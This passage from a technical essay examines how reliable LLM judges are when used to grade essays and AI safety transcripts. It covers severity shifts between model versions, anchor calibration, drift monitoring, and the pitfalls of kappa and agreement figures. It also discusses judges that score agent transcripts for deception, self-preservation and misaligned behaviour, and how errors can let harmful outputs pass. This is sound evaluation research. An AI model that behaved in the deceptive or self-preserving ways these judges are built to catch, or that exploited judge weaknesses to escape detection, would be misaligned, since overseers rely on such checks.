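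On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. All twelve correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Nine of the judges formed five pairs of an older and a newer version:

| Version change | Old judge minus human scores | New judge minus human scores | Shift | Correlation with human scores |
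|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

(Some shifts differ by a point from the columns beside them because of rounding.)

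All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They varied in direction, with Sonnet becoming more lenient in one release and much harsher in the next. A developer who chose judges by correlation would have seen a slight improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, even though the average essay score fell by 133 points.

The ENEM human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and the raters are unknown. That makes the zero point doubtful but doesn't affect the spread between judges. The English essays were each scored by two trained raters, whose averages differed by about 1% of the score range. On the same essays, the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the range. Part of this difference comes from comparing eleven judges with only two people, but on a matched measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

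Temperature hardly affected severity, moving it by at most 9 points. Paraphrasing the rubric mattered more. Afterward, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh in Portuguese but not in English, so a developer who rewords the prompt has to measure severity again. The judges had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason first, and judges that do reason may behave differently.

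Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction swapped some adjacent judges in the ranking, but it changed the ranking less than random corrections would. The study could only have detected large reversals, so it can't rule out small ones.

Sunkavalli's other failed prediction was "silent drift", in which a new version shifts the scores but leaves quadratically weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, practically unchanged. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Unlike correlation, it is affected by severity, so a team that tracks it may notice a change. But kappa does not show whether the new judge is harsher or more lenient, which the team needs to know to correct the scores.

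### Halo

A teacher who likes an essay may give it high marks for grammar, argument and structure. Psychometricians call this the halo effect. An LLM judge that scores a transcript for honesty, harmfulness and flattery in one call could do the same, and its three scores would then reflect a single overall impression.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores that remains after the Rasch model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. In the pre-registered comparison, the judges averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays and trained human raters averaged 0.15 on English ones. The difference just passed the preset threshold. But the judges and human raters had scored different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria.

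The result reversed, with judges now showing less halo than people. On one set of essays the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had previously been between 0 and 0.26, and they rose only because Sunkavalli now fitted people and judges in the same model. A halo figure therefore seems to mean little outside the analysis that produced it, and Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges have more halo than people. The remedy is more certain. Asking for each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

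### Anchor sets and calibration

An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with human scores. The developer runs a judge on it, calculates the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, and subtracts that difference from all the judge's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on held-out essays, after the pre-registered analysis. Ten anchor essays gave most of the benefit, reducing the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, while a hundred reduced it to 160. Subtracting a constant can't remove the rest of the error, which is disagreement about individual essays.

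The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of the essays wrong. In safety testing, where a wrong pass may clear a dangerous response, correcting a harsh judge this way would reduce the total number of errors but increase the kind developers most want to avoid.

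Anchors can also reveal that a judge has changed. The old and new versions score the same essays, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change in Opus needed about 100. As a rough rule, for an 80% chance of detection,

number of anchors ≈ 8 × (SD / shift)²

where SD is the spread of the differences between versions on single essays. In Sunkavalli's data it ranged from 47 to 104 points. A shift half as large takes four times as many anchors, so the developer should first decide how small a shift would matter.

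When a team monitors a chatbot in use, a falling score could mean that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes human-labelled anchors into the stream of new responses. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

A team that repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score will eventually get a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this happened in 75% of score streams where the judge had not changed. Li replaces this test with a running bet against the hypothesis that the judge is the same. If the hypothesis is true, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets, one for each direction on each of five criteria, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10% however long the team monitors the judge.

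With 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five responses, the method detected a real switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs, typically about 500 responses after the switch. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many anchor calls, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. Sparse anchors can also make a change in the judge look like a change in the chatbot. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the monitor using the sparse set reported a worse chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

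### Version changes that a constant cannot correct

Subtracting a constant works only if the new judge differs from the old one by about the same amount everywhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this condition on 348 research proposals with three open-weight judges and their successors, and it failed in a different way for each pair.

| Version change | What happened | Suggested response |
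|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, for weak and strong proposals alike | Recalibrate on anchors |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | The new judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The Mistral case is the most worrying because the judge's output looked normal. It wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, but its final score no longer varied. The same version worked on code reviews, so a test on one kind of material may miss such a failure on another.

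Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on anchor items before switching judge models. They would first check whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking of items has changed by more than a rerun would change it, and finally whether the average has moved. Anchors can misstate the size of a shift, though. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the other proposals. Recalibration still reduced disagreements about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%.

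Upgrading the judge model may not make it more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next gave a statistically reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before, and the newest release still changed 14.7% of its choices when the two answers swapped places.

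Most of these tests asked which of two answers was better, so they reveal little about a judge's severity, because a harsh judge is harsh on both. Two judges that are each right 85% of the time could still disagree on as many as 30% of the comparisons.

Using several judges gives only limited protection against a change in one of them, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one test, taking five votes from the smallest Qwen raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixed panels also gained less than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent.

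### From student essays to transcripts

The argument about correlation applies to any score, and the same companies host the judges used in safety work, so developers should expect severity to shift there too. The size of the shifts on essays can't be used to predict their size in safety work, because even between the Portuguese and English essays, some judges' severity moved by up to 0.84 standard deviations relative to the others.

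The judges' severity seems much smaller for short toxic sentences. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models with human raters on a scale from 1 to 7. The average toxicity score was off by 0.16 points, or under 3% of the range, versus 12% to 31% for the judges of English essays. Long transcripts of an agent's work probably resemble essays more than single sentences, but that is a guess.

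Small errors can still matter when the behaviour is rare. In another task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were given the correct answer and marked responses right or wrong, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. But the share of a judge's errors that came from marking wrong answers right differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Two judges with that accuracy and that difference would have pass rates almost four points apart, a gap nearly as large as the whole 4.6% rate in the developer's safety report.

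A 20-item monitor is also too small when the behaviour is rare. If a new version changes 2% of verdicts, 20 random transcripts will show no change about two times in three. The anchor set should therefore include many harmful and borderline transcripts. Such a set exaggerates or understates the change in the overall rate, so the developer also needs to score a random sample of ordinary transcripts with both versions.

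Changing the judge affects comparisons between graded models less than it affects absolute rates. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges labelled nearly five million responses from eight models, agreed with a kappa of about 0.8, and ranked the models in the same order. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that at least three of four judges agreed in 96.5% of cases on whether an agent had misbehaved.

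Comparisons between models with similar scores are less safe when the judge changes. Anthropic has used a judge model in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it reported a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. A new judge version could produce a difference that small by itself, so the comparison is convincing only if the same version scored both models' transcripts. Developers should keep old transcripts so that a new judge can score them again.

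### Hosted judges and pinned weights

A certificate for a hosted judge covers a model that someone else owns. Sunkavalli tested twelve judges on Amazon's Bedrock platform and lost access to one partway through the study. To detect any change in behaviour, Sunkavalli sent each judge the same 12 essays at intervals. In the check between the Portuguese and English essays, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed. The provider had classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's, so the study has no English results for it.

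According to *Model lifecycle*, AWS currently gives six months' notice before removing most models launched on Bedrock since September 2026, and 45 days' notice for some. During the notice period, existing customers may lose access to a model they haven't used for 15 days. A developer that runs its safety tests only before each release could easily lose access to its certified judge between releases.

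A developer can avoid this by downloading a model with open weights and recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files do. The judge then stays available for as long as the developer keeps the files and the machines to run them, and an outside auditor can run the same model. With a hosted model, even a dated version name doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged, because the customer cannot inspect the weights or the software that serves them. A change in either could have caused Sunkavalli's five shifts.

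Pinned weights seem the better choice for a judge whose scores have to be comparable over years, provided that the model passes the same accuracy tests. Pinning doesn't make a judge good, as Mistral Small 3.2 shows, and the best judge for a task may exist only as a hosted service. If the developer uses a hosted judge, the certificate should lapse when the version changes. The developer should test a successor before the provider removes the old judge, because afterwards nobody can run both on new transcripts to measure the shift in scores.

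## Agreement with human graders as evidence

An anchor set pulls a judge's scores towards human scores, which helps only if the human scores are sound. The usual argument for a judge's validity is that it agrees with people, which also depends on sound human scores. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with people as the most important test of a judge, because developers adopted LLM judges to replace human annotators.

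Psychometricians call a judge's agreement with human graders convergent validity. A new measure gains support if it correlates with an established measure of the same construct, as Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test did with an existing anxiety scale. The established measure must itself be valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt human ratings partly because a review of twenty years of them found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all and gave raters vague instructions. They also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when the human labels are very uncertain.

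### How well people agree with each other

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report the best-known agreement figure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

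A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging better than a typical person. Suppose that on every comparison, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time, because only the person's vote varies. If two people agree 81% of the time, such a judge would agree with a person between 81% and 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range.

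How well people agree also depends on the task. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) has three human labels for each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between people was 0.80. It classes a judge as human-like if the judge's own kappa is close to that average, as GPT-4.5's (0.81) and Claude Sonnet 4's (0.77) were. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons when ties were counted, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if the three possible verdicts are equally common. A judge with a kappa of 0.50 would therefore be well below human agreement on the *Judge's Verdict* items but slightly above it on MT-Bench.

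Agreement also depends on which models are graded. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer could therefore raise a judge's agreement by adding weak models to the test bank, and the same change could raise a reliability coefficient.

### Ties and the gap between exact match and kappa

The largest recent study of agreement is *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They set the temperature to 0 and turned reasoning off, or nearly off, where they could. The judges worked through three benchmarks:

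- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by people
- JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response

For each judge, the study reports kappa and exact match, the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the human label. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

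Correcting for chance cannot explain a gap that large. If the judge and the people each prefer the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and an exact match of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70. The paper's explanation is that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), so chance agreement is about one third. But lower chance agreement would raise kappa, in this case to 0.77.

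The likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Exact match leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa seems to include them, since the paper counts three labels when it works out chance agreement. Suppose that a judge never returns a tie and that people call a share t of the comparisons ties. Observed agreement is then 0.849 × (1 − t), chance agreement is (1 − t)/2, and

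κ = 0.70 × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

With ties on 15% to 16% of the comparisons, kappa falls to the reported 0.51. On this reading, the correction for chance accounts for about 15 points of the 34-point gap and ties account for the other 19. The RewardBench results are consistent with this, because the benchmark has no human ties and all its kappas are within five points of what two balanced labels would give.

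Other studies report agreement both with ties included and with ties excluded. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalised emotional support, pairs of LLM judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties and 82% to 91% without.

Leaving out ties can also hide a judge's inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. The 85% figure leaves out those cases along with the real ties, and covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes.

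The MT-Bench kappas, which run from 0.38 to 0.51, are weak evidence that the judges are poor, because the rough figure for two people on the same benchmark is 0.45, in the middle of that range. A report on a judge should give its agreement with human graders, counting ties, next to the agreement between two people on the same items.

### Preferences and correct answers

On JudgeBench the judges were much further apart, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift between benchmarks as 14 places, but its table of ranks gives 15. Leaving Claude Sonnet 4 out of the table reproduces the smaller number, so the abstract probably describes an earlier version with 20 judges.)

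The MT-Bench ranks mean little by themselves because neighbouring judges' kappas differ by less than 0.01 on average, while a kappa based on 2,391 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.015. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is more serious. It picked the right answer 66% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Llama matches people's preferences nearly as well as the best judges do, but it often fails to identify the correct answer.

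MT-Bench also fails to show progress between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness, which is sensible for a general-purpose judge. If the judge's task is to detect deception in an agent's transcripts, the developer needs gold labels for deception in similar transcripts, and neither benchmark can replace them. Even those labels are useful only if the judge can't guess them from surface features such as length.

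### Repeatable judges that depend on the order of answers

Two judges in the study gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts that nevertheless depended heavily on which answer came first.

| | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with itself on MT-Bench reruns (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| MT-Bench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | 19% | 12% |
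| JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | 37% | 22% |
| Reported position bias on MT-Bench | 0.192 | 0.125 |

Qwen had the highest self-agreement of the judges in the rerun tests and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but a judge that steadily prefers the first answer is making a systematic error, and a rerun test records that error as consistency.

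The position-bias figures are doubtful. The paper defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the answer shown first, with each pair judged in both orders. Without ties, that distance can be at most half the share of verdicts that change with the order. For Qwen the maximum would be about 0.095, but the paper reports 0.192. Ties may explain the excess. The published figure may instead be the share of wins for the first answer minus the share for the second, which is twice the defined distance. In that case neither judge's position bias exceeds the paper's limit of 0.10. The share of verdicts that change with the order doesn't depend on this definition and is the better figure to put on a certificate.

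A test bank can hide position bias completely if the preferred response always comes first. RewardBench's standard loading script for judges that write out a verdict arranges every pair this way, so a judge that always chose the first response would agree with the labels 100% of the time. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order. Otherwise, every judge would have had a kappa of zero, because observed agreement equals chance agreement when all the gold labels are the same.

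### Kappa when the behaviour is rare

Kappa also changes with the frequency of the labels in less extreme cases, which matters for safety work because the behaviour of interest may be rare. For example, a judge might flag 95% of the transcripts that contain a behaviour (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of those that don't (its specificity). Its raw agreement with the gold labels is then 95% however common the behaviour is, but its kappa varies with the behaviour's frequency.

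| Transcripts with the behaviour | Kappa | True alarms in 10,000 | False alarms in 10,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A developer could test this judge on a balanced bank, publish a kappa of 0.90, and then use the judge on transcripts of which 1% contain the behaviour. Five out of six transcripts it flagged would be false positives. If the developer didn't correct for the judge's errors, they would report a rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

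Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong figure for choosing a judge because it depends on how common the behaviour is in the test bank. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.95 in every row above. Their argument starts from the rate that a judge will report when the true rate is x:

reported rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

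The difference between two graded models' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the judge in the table this factor is 0.90, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 9. A judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference.

Collot and colleagues' first example uses a real test bank of 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on plain accuracy and on kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the graded models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

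This argument is weaker for rare behaviours, because false alarms also add random noise to the reported rate. Judge A and Judge B need almost the same number of responses to detect the same difference between two graded models when about 8% of responses contain violations. When 1% do, Judge A needs about 11% more responses, despite its higher balanced accuracy. The simulation drew true rates evenly between 1% and 50%, so most of its cases involved fairly common behaviours.

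A certificate should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of gold labels used to estimate each. Either number can be much smaller than the test bank. If 1% of transcripts are positive, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten positive cases, and a judge that catches only 70% of such cases has about a one in seven chance of catching at least nine of the ten. The developer can add known positive cases if they are as hard to recognise as those that occur in use.

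A judge's specificity has to be very high, so confirming it takes a large sample. If 1% of transcripts are positive, a judge with 95% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99% for half of its alarms to be true. Even if the judge raises no false alarms on 300 negative transcripts, the developer can only just claim, with 95% confidence, that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 1%.

Some behaviours are much rarer than that. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. If that is the share the grader flagged, false alarms were not a problem, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced at least ten times as many flags. Missed cases could still make the estimate too low. If the grader caught only half the biased responses, the true rate could be up to 0.02%.

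### Items on which experts legitimately disagree

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires assuming that each transcript has one correct label, but for some transcripts a careful expert might accept either label. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters have to choose one.

Suppose a test bank has 100 responses. Experts would call 20 clearly harmful and 50 clearly harmless, and would accept either label for the other 30. When the form allows only one answer, they choose "harmless" for those 30. Judge X would accept the same labels as the experts for all 100 responses, but chooses "harmful" for the 30 when it has to pick one. Judge Y chooses "harmless" for the 30 and also labels half of the clearly harmful responses "harmless".

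| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gold labels | 70% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Clearly harmful responses flagged | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Responses flagged that experts could call harmful | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human graders would pick Judge Y, even though Y misses half of the clear cases. Judge X would be much better for a filter that should block anything an expert could reasonably call harmful. For a filter that should block only clear cases, X would block 30 too many responses, but the developer might fix that with one sentence in the rubric.

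Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models, most of them now several generations old, on eleven rating tasks. They asked each model to choose one label and also to list every label it considered reasonable. Models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model chose the negative label for fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Choosing a judge by the usual agreement measures could lead to performance up to 31% worse than choosing by a measure that compares sets of reasonable labels. On some tasks, though, choosing by the usual measures still led to the best judge.

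The size of the effect for real raters is uncertain because the existing data contained only people's single choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would also have accepted another label, and they tried a range of values. A developer can measure this rate directly by asking raters both which label they would choose and which labels they would accept. In their experiments, collecting both answers for 100 items worked almost as well as knowing exactly how the two are related.

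Zheng and colleagues' study offers some evidence that people accept more than one verdict. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. They therefore seem to have found both verdicts defensible in roughly 40% of the disagreements, though some may just have been polite about a plausible explanation.

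When an item is doubtful, a single gold label records how one group of raters settled it, and another careful group might have settled it differently. The developer can remove some of this doubt by adding a rule to the rubric, such as "if the instructions would work only for an expert, label the response harmless". The gold label then records whether that rule applies. Where no rule seems right, the developer can store every label that the experts accept and count the judge as wrong only if it returns a different label. For a filter, the developer also has to decide how many experts must call a response harmful before the filter should block it.

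Some disagreements shouldn't be treated this way because they come from mistakes. If one expert missed a line deep in an agent's log, for example, there is a correct label and that expert should switch to it. Having both experts read the same passage and then asking each whether the other's label is reasonable would separate many of these mistakes from real differences of interpretation.

### Published figures for graders of model behaviour

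Developers have published some agreement figures for judges that grade behaviour, but the samples are small and several of the figures compare one judge with another.

| What the judge graded | Comparison | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 behaviours, *Bloom* | Claude Opus 4.1 and hand labels | 40 transcripts | rank correlation 0.86 |
| 12 behaviours, *Bloom* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hand labels | 40 transcripts | rank correlation 0.75 |
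| Political even-handedness, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 250 prompts | 94% |
| Political even-handedness, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 250 prompts | 92% |
| Political even-handedness, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | kappa 0.76 |
| Political even-handedness, Anthropic | human graders with each other | not stated | 85% |

The only comparisons with human labels in the table come from *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's open-source tool for building behavioural tests. The tool's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly a behaviour is present. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The result is encouraging for the judge as a whole, but it can't support a claim about a particular behaviour, such as self-preservation, because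 each of the twelve behaviours has only three or four transcripts. Gupta and colleagues also note that they refined their prompts on the mistakes of these two models, which probably helped the models come first among the eleven judges tested.

*Bloom* reports how often a behaviour's score reaches 7, so the judge's severity matters as well as its ranking of transcripts. Gupta and colleagues checked severity by sorting scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores. They found no systematic error in the few cases where either the judge or the human scored a transcript low and the other scored it high. Some of those transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others showed behaviour that a reader could interpret either way.

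The figures on political bias come from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tests whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality. Anthropic gives the agreement rates in the notes to its published code, apparently for the 250 prompts on which it used GPT-5 as a second grader. It observes that models were more consistent than human raters. This is weak evidence for the judges, because models from different companies may misread the rubric in the same way.

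Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The rubric should specify whether a polite non-answer counts as even-handed, because that choice can change how the models compare. Some of their scores are very close. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 95% for the two Claude models.

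Institutes outside the companies have published related results. *VERA-MH* reports agreement of at least 0.77 between clinicians and LLM judges, which is more useful than agreement between two models because the clinicians had trained on the rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (RAND's Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' grades with experts' on four benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Giving the judge a single complete rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to simpler baseline judges. The best judge did about as well as non-expert humans in a small pilot, which covered essays and biology questions but not HarmBench.

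The table does not give sensitivity and specificity, so a reader cannot work out what share of a judge's alarms would be correct for a rare behaviour. A sample of 40 transcripts would be too small to determine that share reliably, even if the judge labelled them all correctly. If half of them showed the behaviour, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that the judge's sensitivity was at least 86%, and the same for its specificity. If both were actually 86% and 1% of transcripts showed the behaviour, about 6% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

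## Testing whether a judge responds to the quality it should measure

A judge can agree with human graders without responding to the quality they graded. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a judge that only counts words will match many of their choices. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Jianlin Chen and three colleagues, measures how far such shortcuts could go in the label sets that researchers use to check judges. The team trained simple classifiers that saw only a response's length, its punctuation and similar counts, or short strings of its characters. The classifiers never saw the question, yet they matched 55% to 67% of the labels that say which of two responses is better. Guessing would match 50%. (The paper gives this range for five public sets, but one of the five, HelpSteer2, contains no pairs.)

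The highest figure, 67%, is for the human votes on MT-Bench. GPT-4 matched 85% of those votes when ties were left out, so surface features can't explain all of its agreement. Strings of characters also carry some content, so 67% is a generous estimate of how well style alone predicts the votes. Still, a judge that matched 70% of these votes would have given very little evidence that it responds to quality. RewardBench was designed to keep judges from scoring well by preferring long answers, but Chen and colleagues found that picking the shorter response is right for 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles, was the hardest to predict from surface features, at 54.7%. Reports of a judge's agreement with a label set should include the score of a surface-only classifier on the same labels.

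### Invariance and sensitivity

A more direct test is to edit a response and ask the judge for a second verdict. Turning a paragraph into bullet points doesn't change the quality being measured, so the verdict should stay the same. But deleting the quantities and ingredient names from instructions for making a poison may make the response harmless under the rubric, in which case the verdict should change. *SANE* (2026), a system that writes such tests automatically for a given judge, traces this pair of requirements to CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software.

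Chen and colleagues turn the two requirements into two numbers:

- invariance, S = the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same
- sensitivity, R = the share of construct-altering edits after which the verdict changes

(Sensitivity in this sense concerns changes to a text. It differs from the share of harmful transcripts that a judge flags, which has the same name.)

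A judge that calls every response harmless has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that reversed its verdict after any edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Every combination in between is also possible, so a developer can't infer R from a high S. Most research on judges' robustness has measured only S, by checking whether verdicts stay the same after changes of length, layout or order. A certificate would need separate minimums for S and R rather than a minimum average, because the two useless judges described above both average 0.5.

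For judges that return a score, S and R also depend on the pass mark. If many responses score close to it, small edits of both kinds will push responses across it, which lowers S and raises R. If nearly all responses score well above it, hardly any verdicts will change. Comparing two judges fairly therefore requires setting their pass marks so that S is about the same for both, then comparing R.

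### Allowing for verdicts that change by themselves

A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict has an R of 0.50, which is higher than six of the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested. Its S is also 0.50. More generally, if a judge ignores the text and answers "harmful" with probability p, then

R = 2p(1 − p) and S = 1 − R

so S and R add up to 1 for every judge that ignores the text, including the one that never changes its verdict. A changed verdict is evidence of sensitivity only to the extent that such changes are more common than they are on unedited items.

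Suppose a developer has 100 responses that experts call harmful. For each one, its staff write one copy with a new layout and another without the usable details. The experts call the second copy harmless. Two judges then label every original twice and every copy once.

| Comparison with the original's first verdict | Judge A: verdicts that changed | Judge B: verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same response again | 2 | 40 |
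| New layout | 5 | 42 |
| Usable details removed | 45 | 48 |

Judge A responds more to the removal of the harmful details, even though Judge B has the higher R (0.48 against 0.45). Forty of Judge B's verdicts changed when the text stayed the same, so only 8 points of its R could be a response to the edit. With 100 responses, the margin of error on that difference is about ±14 points, so Judge B may not be responding at all. The same correction leaves Judge A with a response of 43 points, ±10. The layout edits also need this correction. The new layout added only two changed verdicts for Judge B and three for Judge A, although Judge B's S is 0.58 and Judge A's is 0.95.

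This correction reversed a ranking in real data. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) edited the safety policy that a judge applies and left the agent's transcript unchanged. Rewording the policy without altering its meaning changed about 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 4.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, so Haiku seemed steadier. But GPT-5.4-mini also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when given the identical prompt again, while Haiku changed only 0.7%. Subtracting these rates leaves 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Haiku.

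Subtracting the rerun rate can also hide a real response. Suppose a judge answers "harmful" with probability p on the original and q on the edited copy. The chance that the two verdicts differ, minus the average chance that two runs on the same text differ, is exactly

(p − q)²

If the edit lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the excess is 0.36. If it lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, the excess is only 0.04, although the judge has clearly responded to the edit. In a discarded pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, noise hid the whole effect of wording in this way.

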